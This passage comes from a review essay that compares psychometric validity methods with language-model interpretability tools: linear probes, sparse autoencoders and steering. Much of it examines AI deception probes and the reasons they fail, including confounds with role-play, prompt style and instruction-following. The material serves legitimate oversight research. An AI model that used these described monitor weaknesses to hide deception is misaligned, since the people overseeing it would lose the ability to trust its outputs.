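Marks accepted another kind of experiment as fair, in which people use their understanding of the features to choose which to keep. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something similar. They started with eight features per task, used OpenAI's o1 model to rank them by relevance based on their descriptions, and dropped the lowest-ranked. This raised the AUROC on the changed texts by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for another task, much less than changing the texts had lowered it.

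Testing the objection directly requires a perfect dictionary, which only synthetic data can supply. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) created features of varying strength and packed them into fewer activations. They labelled each example by whether feature 1 was stronger than 0.5. They left certain combinations of features out of the training data and tested on those combinations.

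A small example shows why this could defeat an ordinary probe. Suppose three features share two activations, with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and that their strengths are z₁, z₂ and z₃. The training data pair feature 2 with either feature 1 or feature 3. A probe with the weights (1, 0.58) then gives these scores:

features 1 and 2: z₁

features 2 and 3: −z₃

features 1 and 3: z₁ − z₃

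With a threshold of 0.5, the probe makes no mistakes in training. But when features 1 and 3 first occur together, at strengths of 0.9 and 0.6, the score is 0.3, so the probe misses feature 1. Someone who knew the three directions, and that at most two features could be active with positive strengths, could work out all the strengths.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues reached an accuracy of about 0.97 on the new combinations when they used the true dictionary and an algorithm that solves for the best sparse entries on each input separately. This held at every size they tried, up to 10,000 features. When they learned the dictionary by a classical method instead, they reached 0.92 with up to 500 features, against 0.83 for a linear probe, but did worse than the probe at larger sizes. SAEs had no consistent advantage over the linear probe at any size. Replacing an SAE's encoder with the slower per-input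 algorithm hardly helped, because the SAE's directions were wrong.

So a perfect dictionary can improve generalisation. Marks said only that it might not. The synthetic data also favoured the dictionary, because the label depended on exactly one feature, and that feature varied in strength. If feature 1 in the small example were always either absent or at full strength, it would be present in training exactly when feature 3 was absent. A probe on the true features could then use either one, and it would be impossible to tell from the labels which was right. Harmful intent may also have no single feature of its own, a possibility the DeepMind team raised.

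It is unclear how often real models are in the favourable situation. Barin-Pacela and colleagues give rough formulas for how many activations it takes to recover n features when k are active at once. Leaving out constants, sparse methods need k·ln(n/k) and linear methods need k²·ln(n/k)/ln k. For a million features with 100 active, sparse methods need about 920 activations and linear methods about 20,000. A layer with 4,096 activations falls between these, so a linear probe could miss features that a sparse method would recover. These figures depend on guesses about n and k, though, and the DeepMind probe's near-perfect scores show that linear methods are enough for some important properties.

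The researchers also compared the methods on real activations, using eight text-classification tasks from *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for comparing SAEs. In Gemma 2 2B, the classical method averaged 95.8%, a linear probe on the raw activations 95.6% and an SAE 94.6%. The methods ranked in the same order as on the smaller synthetic problems, but the differences were small. The test texts were also the same kind as the training texts, so these tasks couldn't test whether the better dictionary helps with new combinations.

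### A catalogue read from the output weights

If an SAE's training finds something valuable, the SAE should beat a dictionary that required no training. Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, built one from the table of weights that a language model uses to choose its next token. The table has one row for each token in the vocabulary. They kept only the sign of each weight, positive or negative, and grouped tokens, such as "Paris" and "Parigi", whose rows had similar patterns of signs. Each group became a feature, scored by the share of its typical signs that also appear in the activations.

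They compared 16,000 such features with an SAE of 16,384 features on Gemma 3 4B. The four tasks, also from *SAEBench*, were to identify a text's news topic, its encyclopaedia category, its language, or the profession of the person it described. For each dictionary, they used labels to pick the best few features, then fitted a probe on them.

| Features in the probe | Trained SAE | Catalogue from the output weights |
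|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.891 | 0.837 |
| 5 | 0.940 | 0.921 |
| 20 | 0.949 | 0.945 |
| 50 | 0.944 | 0.946 |

Nalagatla and colleagues tested four layers and found that the SAE was better than the catalogue when the probe could use only a few features. With 50 features, the catalogue matched the SAE at three of the layers and was 0.032 behind at the earliest. An SAE with sixteen times as many features did no better than the catalogue on the two tasks they checked.

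The catalogue can therefore rival a trained SAE on tasks that suit it. The catalogue consists of groups of related words, and a text's topic, its language and the profession of the person it describes are mostly evident from its words. Whether a statement is a lie usually depends on something other than its words. For deception, the catalogue would be more useful as a control, because an SAE that does no better may have learned little beyond vocabulary.

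### Steering

A direction that detects a property can also be used to change a model's behaviour. To steer a model, a researcher adds a multiple of the direction to its activations while it writes, replacing h with h + αw. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both detection and steering on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, at two layers of each. The 500 concepts for each layer came from published descriptions of SAE features, and another language model wrote 144 labelled training examples for each concept.

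To score steering, a language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it included the concept (c), followed the instruction (i) and read fluently (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

The combined score is zero if any of the three ratings is zero. In an example from later work, researchers strengthened a feature for alcohol and asked the model how to say "good evening" in French. The model answered "Bonsoir" and then advised the user to drink responsibly. The ratings were 2, 2 and 1, which gives a combined score of 1.5.

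| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both purposes | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with the labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
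| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |

The low detection score for SAEs comes mainly from the feature descriptions. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose a feature from the same SAE, the AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. Even then, the SAE only matched a classifier that counts words. The SAE features were at a disadvantage even though the list of concepts came from them.

Linear probes are among the best detectors but are worse at steering than SAE features. One likely reason is that a regression, unlike the difference of means, also gives weight to activations that help prediction only by cancelling irrelevant influences. Adding those weights to the activations disturbs the model without adding the concept. A direction's success at predicting a criterion is therefore weak evidence that it controls the behaviour.

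Selecting SAE features for detection did not improve steering either. The score was 0.157 with this selection and 0.165 without it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) offers an explanation. Most features it examines either respond to a concept in the input or push the model's output towards it, and only a few do both. At one layer of the 9B model, steering with features chosen by their effect on the output scored highest among the methods that intervene on activations. At the other layer, it reached 90.7% of the best method's score. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also reports that the features most strongly associated with a behaviour are not the best set for steering, and suggests adding related features that split off from the same concept.

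Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used human labels to choose features. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with subjects such as "baseball", and matched each tag with the feature that best predicted it, which is criterion keying applied to a dictionary. They then removed features with little effect on the output and kept the 50 best matches. On several forums, the average steering score was about equal to the score Wu and colleagues had reported for LoRA, but still below the score for prompting.

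Jørgensen and Hansen go further in their title, claiming that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. Their results support this only in part, because they compared their scores with LoRA's published score on a different set of concepts. Their forum tags were apparently easier, since prompting also did better on them than on the original concepts, and LoRA might have scored higher on them too. They also failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B well with SAEs trained for that model. Still, they showed that poor feature selection explains much of the original result.

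In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that SAEs with more interpretable features tended to be somewhat better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs of five types and six levels of sparsity on three models. They measured interpretability by whether a language model could use a feature's description to predict where the feature would be active, and steering by the AxBench score. The rank correlation between the two (Kendall's τ) was 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, the SAE with the more interpretable features also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

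The link was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54. Among SAEs with about 520 active features it was −0.22, but there were only 15 SAEs at each sparsity level, so that figure is compatible with no link.

Wang and colleagues then selected the features that, when strengthened, most changed the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. Steering scores were 52.5% higher than with the earlier selection by output effect, and their correlation with interpretability fell to about zero. Part of that fall may be statistical, because correlations usually shrink when the remaining cases vary less. Either way, a team that wants to steer a model should test features by steering with them rather than rely on how clear their descriptions are.

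### The method and the particular SAE

Many of these comparisons used the same family of public SAEs, called Gemma Scope, so some of the failures could be specific to those SAEs. The DeepMind result depends partly on the training text, since training on more chat data closed half of the gap. The 0.695 in AxBench depends on automatic descriptions, which tend to be about individual words and miss more abstract concepts, so better descriptions could raise the score without any change to the SAE.

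A low training loss does not guarantee that an SAE will do well in such tests. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) reports SAEs that preserved a model's ability to predict text about equally well but differed considerably on several SAEBench measures. One fine-tuning method improved scores on some of these measures and worsened them on others. A good or bad result from one SAE is therefore weak evidence about other SAEs.

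Other findings are harder to attribute to a particular SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 on a smaller model. The newer designs did slightly better as probes, but the improvement was not statistically significant. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained several types of SAE from scratch on synthetic data that fit the method's assumptions, and even with more data the SAEs did not match the linear probes. These results count against the usual way of training SAEs but not against dictionaries in general, since the true dictionary worked very well on the same synthetic data.

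### Harder criteria

In 1972 Goldberg found that keyed personality scales did better on criteria that were hard to predict, and homogeneous scales did better on easy ones. The language-model results look similar at first. A linear probe beat the SAE by only one percentage point on the SAEBench tasks, but no single SAE feature could fit even the training data on harmful intent.

But a linear probe predicted harmful intent almost perfectly, so it was hard to predict only from one feature or a few. This fits one possible explanation of Goldberg's result, that a factor works well when the criterion happens to match it, better than it fits the idea that difficulty itself favours keying. The deception results in *Beyond Liars' Bench* fit neither idea very well, because SAE features nearly tied with raw activations on a property that other researchers had found spread over many directions.

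The share of the information that a probe can use probably matters too. The 27 narrow personality factors that tied with keying used all 135 items, while a probe on 16 SAE features leaves out almost the whole dictionary. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes improved when they used more features and when the SAE allowed more features to be active at once. But these changes also make the probe harder to interpret, which removes part of the reason for using an SAE.

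Keying works less well when the criterion mixes several kinds of behaviour. Natarajan and colleagues found that the best single probe for all kinds of deception raised the AUROC by only 0.032 over their baseline, while matching a probe to each kind raised it by 0.108. They chose those matches after seeing the results, so 0.108 is an upper estimate. Their tests on synthetic data suggest that a team could come close to it if it knew in advance which kind of deception to expect. For a coding agent, that could mean fitting one probe to false reports of test results and another to concealed actions.

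## Checking what the score measures

A deception probe can be accurate on new cases and still respond to something other than deception. Personality scales have the same problem, and cross-validation doesn't reveal it.

### Predicting height from worry

Revelle and colleagues keyed a scale to height, using their larger online sample. In people whose answers they had not used to build it, the scale correlated with height at 0.35, about as well as similar scales predicted education. The items most closely related to both height and gender were about panicking easily, getting overwhelmed by emotions and being a worrier. Women are shorter than men on average, and in this sample they agreed with these items more often. Gender, with women coded higher, correlated with height at −0.65.

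A tester who suspects a third variable can allow for it with a partial correlation. For an item x, height h and gender g, this is

(r_xh − r_xg·r_gh) / √((1 − r_xg²)(1 − r_gh²))

Suppose an item correlates with height at −0.20 and with being a woman at 0.30, both invented figures. The top of the fraction is then −0.20 + 0.195, and the partial correlation is about −0.01. A clothing company that used such items to guess its female customers' heights would learn almost nothing.

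Keying accepts any item that predicts, but Revelle and colleagues point out that factor scores carry the same confound. When they predicted height from the Big Five or from the 27 narrow factors, the weights were almost exactly the reverse of those for gender. Among the Big Five, neuroticism had the largest weight for both, at 0.18 for gender and −0.14 for height. The neuroticism scale may measure neuroticism well, but it would be a mistake to treat a weighted sum that predicts height as a measure of height. A regression on well-named dictionary features could lead to the same mistake.

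### Probes that follow the prompt

In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), Sahoo, Jain and colleagues looked for different kinds of reasoning inside Qwen3-14B. They took 250 questions from each of three collections, which they treated as tests of deduction, induction and abduction (choosing the best explanation). At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy in cross-validation. But each kind came from a single collection, so a probe that recognised the collection's style would have done just as well.

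The researchers then removed from the activations whatever they could predict from the collection, the number of answer choices and the length of the response. Accuracy fell to chance, and they concluded that the probe had detected only format. That conclusion goes further than the evidence allows, because the collection and the kind of reasoning coincide exactly in these data, and removing one also removes the other. Nobody can tell from this experiment which of them the probe used.

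To find out, researchers need cases in which one property is present without the other. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built such cases for lying. They had three models answer factual questions, once as an ordinary assistant and once in the role of someone who would get the answer wrong, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In the resulting 8,916 responses, every false answer followed a role-play prompt and every true answer followed the assistant prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. The researchers then removed that clue by placing both the true and the false answers after the same role-play prompt.

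They also made test sets in which truth conflicted with some other property. In one, the model was told to put its answer to a sum in square brackets. The correct answer appeared in round brackets and a wrong answer in square ones, so the true answer broke the instruction. The table gives the AUROC for telling true answers from false ones in Llama 3.3 70B. A value below 0.5 means the probe tended to rank the false answers as more truthful.

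| Training data for the probe | Different prompts | Same role-play prompt | True answer breaks the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Scenarios with a reason to lie or be truthful | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
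| True and false statements, plus orders to answer falsely | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

All six probes look useful in the first column. The last column suggests that the first five had largely learned to detect whether the model was following instructions. A probe can easily learn this by accident, because developers train models to be honest, so a model that makes a false statement is usually also breaking its instructions.

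The researchers trained the sixth probe themselves, partly on cases in which the model had orders to answer falsely, so its perfect score in the last column is expected. Its score of 0.976 when both answers followed the same role-play prompt is better evidence, since the training data contained no such characters. But other confounds probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three special test sets but scored only 0.171 with the same role-play prompt.

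A reversed score does not show that the model no longer represents the truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) makes this point about probes trained only on cases in which the model complies with a request for true answers. In those cases the true answer is also the requested answer, so the labels cannot show which one the probe follows. The paper therefore recommends fitting truth probes on both compliant and deceptive cases, if labelled deceptive examples exist.

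Natarajan and colleagues found that the choice of instructions affected a probe's accuracy far more than the choice of factual sentences. They inferred that such probes detect the intent to deceive and not the content of the statement. But different instructions also change the role the model plays and what counts as obeying. The probe in the second row of the table comes from nearly the same kind of instructions, and its score fell from 0.862 to 0.438 once both answers followed the same prompt. So the instructions do have a large effect, but intent is only one possible reason for it.

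### What makes a score a measure

Meehl defended criterion keying in 1945, but a paper he later wrote with Cronbach, *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), says that a tester also has to investigate construct validity whenever no available criterion fully defines the attribute being tested. The paper defines a construct as an attribute, such as anxiety, that people are assumed to have and to show in their test performance.

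"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" gives the example of an imaginary test that correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation shows how well the test predicts sweating, with no interpretation needed. But if the tester claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, someone else can reply that it measures academic ambition, and the tester needs further results to answer them. Suppose the test also correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, at 0.55 with how badly electric shocks disrupt a person's thinking and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class, career aims or values. These results together fit what we would expect if the test measured proneness to anxiety rather than academic ambition.

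Cronbach and Meehl use the term "nomological network" for the laws that connect a construct with observations and with other constructs. One example is the MMPI's scale for psychopathic deviance, which its builders keyed to a group of psychiatric patients. Later studies found high scores among professional actors, high school students who later dropped out, and hunters who had carelessly shot someone. No single criterion covers all of these people, yet clinicians who knew the scale could have guessed each result. A deception score should likewise rise when a model deceives in ways unlike the score's training data, such as by concealing a goal, and stay low when the model makes an honest mistake.

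In this approach, the criterion can also be wrong. If a test of rigidity disagrees with a psychiatrist's rating, the error may be in the rating. People first accepted thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with what felt hot, but the readings proved more consistent than touch, and people now trust the thermometer when the two disagree. A probe could in principle become more trustworthy than the labels used to train it, but a team would need evidence beyond those labels to know.

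The users of a measure also have to agree on what the construct means. Cronbach and Meehl imagine one psychologist who uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another who includes repressed hostility. Evidence that a test fits one definition can show that it does not fit the other. Deception researchers already disagree in this way about whether a probe should respond when a model says something false while playing a role. Von Klinski and colleagues want the probe to flag the statement, because the user reads the same false statement whether or not the model is playing a role. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) counts it as a false alarm when a deception probe responds to a model playing a medieval peasant, being openly sarcastic or translating someone else's deceptive line, and it finds that probes often do.

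Jane Loevinger argued in 1957 against relying on predictive validity alone. Revelle and Garner explain her reasoning: predictive validity changes with every criterion, so it cannot be a lasting property of the test. She thought only construct validity stays the same when people use a test in a new setting. The probes in the table have the same problem with predictive validity, since each has a different AUROC in every column.

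In 2004 Denny Borsboom and colleagues proposed a simpler definition. A test is a valid measure of an attribute if variation in the attribute causes variation in the scores. The height scale does not meet this definition, because growing taller does not make people worry less. Revelle and Garner find the definition awkward for predictions over long periods, presumably because an outcome ten years from now cannot have caused today's answers. The definition also allows a score to have several causes. A probe that responds to both deception and role-play would be a valid measure of each, and a user who saw a high score would not know which one had caused it.

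### Several traits, several methods

Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske devised a way to check what a test score measures in 1959. The tester measures several traits, each by several methods, and arranges all the correlations in a multitrait-multimethod matrix. Different measures of the same trait should correlate strongly (convergent validity), and measures of different traits should correlate weakly (discriminant validity). If different traits correlate mainly when the same method measures them, the method is affecting the scores.

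Revelle and Garner show such a matrix for five personality traits. The data come from a study by Zola and colleagues, in which 908 people answered questions about themselves and were also rated by friends and acquaintances. The averages below are corrected for the unreliability of the measures.

| Correlation between | Average |
|---|---|
| Self-report and peer rating of the same trait | 0.72 |
| Self-reports of different traits | 0.18 |
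| Self-report of one trait and peer rating of another | 0.09 |
| Peer ratings of different traits | 0.41 |

The first figure is far above the next two, so the traits are distinguishable and people largely agree about who has them. The 0.09 makes the measures look slightly better than they are, because positive and negative values cancel. Without their signs, the published correlations average about 0.17. The 0.41 suggests a method effect, perhaps because people rate friends they like well on everything.

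An average across traits can also hide one that is measured poorly. For openness, self-reports and peer ratings correlate at only 0.49. Peer ratings of openness correlate just as highly with peer ratings of agreeableness, and slightly more highly with those of emotional stability. A peer's openness rating is therefore hard to interpret by itself.

A team could do the same for a deception score. It would collect equal numbers of transcripts for all eight combinations of deceptive or honest, role-play or not, and sensitive topic or not, so that the three properties are uncorrelated. For each property, it would then fit a probe, choose a dictionary feature by its description, and ask a judge (a person or another model) to rate the transcripts. This gives nine scores and 36 correlations. The next table gives **invented figures** for the 21 correlations that involve a deception score.

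| | Deception probe | Deception feature | Judge's deception rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception probe | – | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Deception feature | 0.12 | – | 0.16 |
| Judge's deception rating | 0.48 | 0.16 | – |
| Role-play probe | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Role-play feature | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Judge's role-play rating | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Sensitive-topic probe | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| Sensitive-topic feature | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
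| Judge's sensitive-topic rating | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.25 |

The deception probe correlates at 0.48 with the judge's rating of deception, but it correlates just as strongly with the judge's rating of role-play, so it apparently responds to invention of any kind. The deception feature correlates weakly with the other two deception scores and strongly with all three measures of sensitive topics, so it is mislabelled and is a decent detector of those topics. Squaring its correlation with the topic probe, as Cronbach and Meehl do in a similar case, suggests that at least 52% of its variance is unrelated to deception. The judge's ratings of different properties correlate with one another at 0.25 although the properties are independent, which is a method effect like the one among the peers.

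This works only if the methods are reasonably independent. If the team trained the probe on the same judge's labels, some of the 0.48 would come from shared error. A probe and a dictionary feature are also computed from the same activations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than either one's agreement with a contradiction in a tool's output.

Researchers have filled in little of this matrix for real dictionaries. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study*, an unsigned assessment on a project website, draws up a similar grid for SAE features but can fill in only the agreement between training runs. It also notes that researchers rarely test whether a "deception" feature stays inactive on sarcasm, fiction and hypothetical cases.

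### Control tasks and feature labels

A flexible probe may also learn an answer that the model never computed. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to detect this. The researcher gives each word an arbitrary label, such as 1 for "whale" and 0 for "bank", and trains the same kind of probe to predict the labels. Each word keeps its label in the test data, so a probe can succeed by memorising words, whereas shuffling the labels of individual examples would leave it nothing to learn. If the probe scores 0.95 on the real task and 0.93 on the control, the first score is weak evidence about the model.

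For a deception probe, a team could assign the arbitrary labels to topics. A probe that learned these labels easily might also have learned which topics the lies in its training data happened to be about. Control tasks are less useful against confounds like the one in the reasoning experiment. The model does represent the style of a question collection, so a simple probe could fail the control task, as it should, and still be detecting style.

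A dictionary feature needs a different check, because its name comes from an automatic description. One test is whether another model can use the description to predict where the feature is active. Scores are respectable, with median accuracies of 0.75 for whole passages and 0.76 for highlighted tokens in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025). But Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, point out that this scoring is entirely correlational. It also doesn't distinguish a feature with no clear meaning from a clear feature that is poorly described.

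Paulo and Belrose designed a task that judges the feature alone, without a description. The evaluator sees four short passages on which a feature was active and one on which it wasn't, and has to pick out the odd one. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. When Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves, they succeeded 64% of the time over 105 features, and 78% of the time when the passages came from the feature's strongest activations. Most features therefore have some pattern that a person can recognise. The task doesn't check whether a given description of that pattern is correct.

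To check what the score measures, the tester needs passages on which a feature's proposed name and its rivals give different predictions. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, built such passages for features that were much more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. They took the 100 features with the largest difference in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They then inserted a few of the tokens most associated with each feature, such as "wait", into text that contained no reasoning. This activated between 45% and 90% of the features, depending on the combination. For the rest, a language model wrote other text without reasoning that activated the feature, and reworded real reasoning so that the feature was no longer active, and no feature passed every test.

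The standard was strict, since a feature could contribute to reasoning and still respond to "wait". But Ma and colleagues also give a reason to expect such results from sparse dictionaries. Suppose reasoning text adds two things to the activations: a fixed cue of strength 1 along one direction, and a varied part, also of total strength 1, spread over 100 other directions. Each of those directions gets only about 0.1. With a penalty of 0.4 on the sum of the entries, the best sparse solution subtracts 0.2 from the size of every entry and sets anything smaller than 0.2 to zero. The cue survives with an entry of 0.8. Their theorem limits what survives of the varied part to

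b²·√(2/π)·exp(−u²/2)/u, where u = λ√(k − 1)/(2b)

Here b is the strength of the varied part, k − 1 is the number of directions it covers, and λ is the penalty. In the example u is 2, so on average the dictionary keeps no more than about 5% of the varied part's squared strength, even though it contains all the right directions. Similarly, if lies take many forms but often include the same stock phrase, a dictionary may produce a clear feature for the phrase and capture the rest only weakly.

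Names can also be too broad. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) describes earlier evidence that writing a language in the Latin alphabet instead of its usual script activates largely different features. It uses Serbian for a fairer test, because Serbs normally write in both Cyrillic and Latin. If a feature is active on a word in only one of these alphabets, its name shouldn't refer only to the word's meaning.

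### Changing the direction

Correlations cannot show whether a direction affects the model's behaviour. Researchers can test this by strengthening or removing the direction and observing what the model does. If worry and height were activations, researchers could increase worry and see that height did not change.

Cronbach and Meehl also valued experiments, but they would change the person's state or instructions and see whether the score followed. For instance, if scores shift greatly when people hear "make yourself look good to an employer", the test is a weaker measure of their typical behaviour. Experiments of this kind also provide the evidence that Borsboom's definition calls for, since they show the attribute changing the score. Steering instead changes the quantity behind the score and looks for an effect on behaviour. A measure can pass one kind of experiment and fail the other.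 A thermometer, for example, responds to the temperature of a room, but warming it does not heat the room. Linear probes may be similar, since they were among the best detectors and the worst steering methods in the benchmark comparison.

A large enough push in any direction can change a model's behaviour, so researchers who steer a model should also try random directions of the same strength. When Sahoo and colleagues pushed activations from one kind of reasoning towards another, their measure of recovered accuracy was 40.0%, compared with an average of 31.7% for 20 random directions. The reported p-value of 0.286 means that five of the random directions did at least as well, so the result is weak evidence that the chosen direction had a specific effect.

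Researchers can misname a feature even when changing it has a specific effect. Ma and colleagues note that strengthening a feature for the word "wait" could make a model write "wait" more often and change what it writes next, although the feature does not represent reconsidering. The amount of strengthening also matters. According to Mechanistic Validity, researchers often set features to five or ten times their usual activation, and the model may then behave in ways it never would otherwise.

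A lack of effect is also ambiguous. If a model represents deception along 20 or more directions, as some probing results suggest, removing one may change nothing because the others carry the same information.

### Concepts that occur together

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested probes and SAEs on two models, Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. They generated 382,884 sentences from a grammar that set four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (past or present), sentiment, and subject area. This let them control how often two values, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together in the training data.

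Probes identified the concepts considerably better than SAEs. Like most of the SAEs, they began to do worse once the correlation between two concepts passed about 0.5. That is a moderate correlation. With equal numbers of deceptive and honest examples, it arises when three quarters of the deceptive ones involve role-play and one quarter of the honest ones do. One type of SAE, the sparse shift autoencoder, performed steadily until the two concepts always occurred together. At that point, no method can separate them without further assumptions.

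Most SAE features responded to a single concept, but each concept was spread over many features, and a probe needed at least ten of them before adding more made little difference. Steering was less selective. Mueller and colleagues chose the feature with the most influence on each concept, set it to five times its maximum, and measured the effects with probes on the final layer. The intended concept changed, but in most of their SAEs this change was on average only about a quarter to a third as large as the combined changes in unrelated concepts. Training the SAEs on nearly uncorrelated concepts did little to change this.

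The side effects were at least predictable, because steering with two features at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. A few features were much more selective than average. The main steering results show that strengthening a feature that responds to only one concept can still affect several others. They cover only SAE features, so they don't show that probe directions would have had fewer side effects. The study is also limited to four concepts and formulaic sentences, and it uses probes, not text the model wrote, to measure the effects of steering.

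### The wrong property or the wrong name

A probe is named after its training labels, and its typical error is to detect accurately a different property that coincides with them. Testing won't reveal the error if the two properties also coincide in the test data. Researchers can correct it by adding examples in which the properties occur separately, as von Klinski and colleagues did with orders to answer falsely, but they have to suspect the confound first. In *The Proxy Presumption*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) suggest another remedy for measures based on text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent whole texts. A language model rewrites the text to remove the property of interest and keep everything else, and the researcher subtracts the rewritten text's score from the original's. To measure deception, researchers would compare each transcript with an honest version on the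 same topic and in the same style. The subtraction cancels even confounds that nobody has identified, provided the rewriting leaves them unchanged.

A feature learned without labels can't pick up a coincidence between labels and topics, although it can merge concepts that occur together in its training text. The typical error is to give it the wrong name. That mistake is often easier to discover than a coincidence in the labels, because a misnamed deception feature usually does badly on labelled cases of deception. It is also easier to correct, since the direction may still be stable and the team can rename the feature, much as clinicians replaced "hypochondriasis" with "Scale 1".

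That advantage shrinks when a team uses labels to choose the feature. Ma and colleagues chose candidate features by how well each one separated reasoning from other text, which is keying applied to a dictionary. Many of the top-ranked features detected words like "wait" but took their names from the labels.

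## Testing the measure on new cases

A team can test a deception score on new cases by setting aside some of the transcripts it collected and scoring those. It can also score a different kind of input, such as agent transcripts if it trained the probe on chat. Or it can test the score on a changed version of the model, since developers keep fine-tuning the models they deploy. Personality testers could similarly set aside some respondents, or give a test in another country or to a later generation.

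Cross-validation, which tests a measure on cases set aside from the same collection, can expose items that fit by chance, but not a coincidence that runs through the whole collection. Suppose 95% of the deceptive transcripts and 5% of the honest ones are negotiations. A probe that detects only negotiation will be right about 95% of the time on both the training transcripts and those set aside. If the model is later used where negotiations make up half of each group, the probe will be right only half the time. Collecting ten times as many transcripts in the same way would not reveal the problem.

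### Minnesotans and other people

The MMPI's main comparison group was visitors to hospitals in Minneapolis. According to *Objective Personality Testing*, they were largely White Midwesterners of Scandinavian, German and Irish descent, with an average of eight years of schooling. They were also willing to spend four or five hours on a psychologist's questionnaire after waiting at a hospital for a relative.

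Hathaway and McKinley used this group to select items, but it also supplied the norms, the typical scores that give any one person's score its meaning. The MMPI reports each scale as a T score:

T = 50 + 10(x − m)/s

Here x is the person's raw score, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation in the norm group. Suppose the Minnesotans average 14 on a scale, with a standard deviation of 4. A raw score of 22 then gives a T score of 70, which clinicians would consider high. In a population that averages 17 with a standard deviation of 5, the same answers would give an unremarkable 60.

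These figures are invented, but real groups did differ from the Minnesotans. Male teenagers tended to score high on the psychopathy and mania scales. Graduate students, including women, tended to score towards the masculine end of the Masculinity-Femininity scale. Some items also became dated. One was about liking mechanics magazines, and a person who has never seen such a magazine has to answer on some other basis.

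The revised test, the MMPI-2, came out in 1989 with norms from about 2,600 adults across the United States. Its developers removed outdated and offensive wording but did not try to correct known weaknesses in the clinical scales. A version for adolescents followed in 1992, with norms from 1,620 people aged 14 to 18. Researchers did not publish rebuilt clinical scales until 2003. To build them, they removed a component of general distress that the old scales shared.

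New norms change which scores count as high but not how people rank within a group, so they can't repair a scale whose items fail to separate patients from others in that group. Similarly, if a deception probe gives honest medical conversations higher scores than honest small talk, the team can set a separate threshold for medical conversations. But no threshold will help if the probe also does poorly at ranking deceptive medical conversations above honest ones. If the team can label some cases in the new setting, the AUROC on those cases will show which problem it has.

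### The Big Five in other languages

For factors, researchers can check whether the same ones appear when they start again with other people and other words. John, Naumann and Soto (2008), in *Paradigm Shift to the Integrative Big-Five Trait Taxonomy*, reviewed such attempts for the Big Five. Researchers often compare two versions of a factor with a congruence coefficient:

Σaᵢbᵢ / √(Σaᵢ² · Σbᵢ²)

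Here aᵢ is the loading of a word in one language, and bᵢ is the loading of its translation in the other. This is the cosine similarity that interpretability researchers use to compare dictionary directions.

One study matched 126 words across English, Dutch and German. The coefficients between corresponding factors were all above 0.70, except for openness in Dutch and English. The study's researchers were disappointed, but John and colleagues found the result encouraging. When they allowed for the instability of the factors within each language, the English-German coefficients rose to between 0.84 and 0.93. These corrected figures estimate how well the factors would agree if each study had measured them perfectly, so they are higher than any observed coefficients.

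Results from less closely related languages are more mixed. In Hungarian, a five-factor solution split agreeableness in two and had no factor for intellect or openness, which appeared only when the researchers extracted six factors. Two Italian teams began with the same vocabulary and found different factors. Across the studies available by 2007, the fifth factor was the least consistent, and solutions with two or three factors were often more robust than the Big Five.

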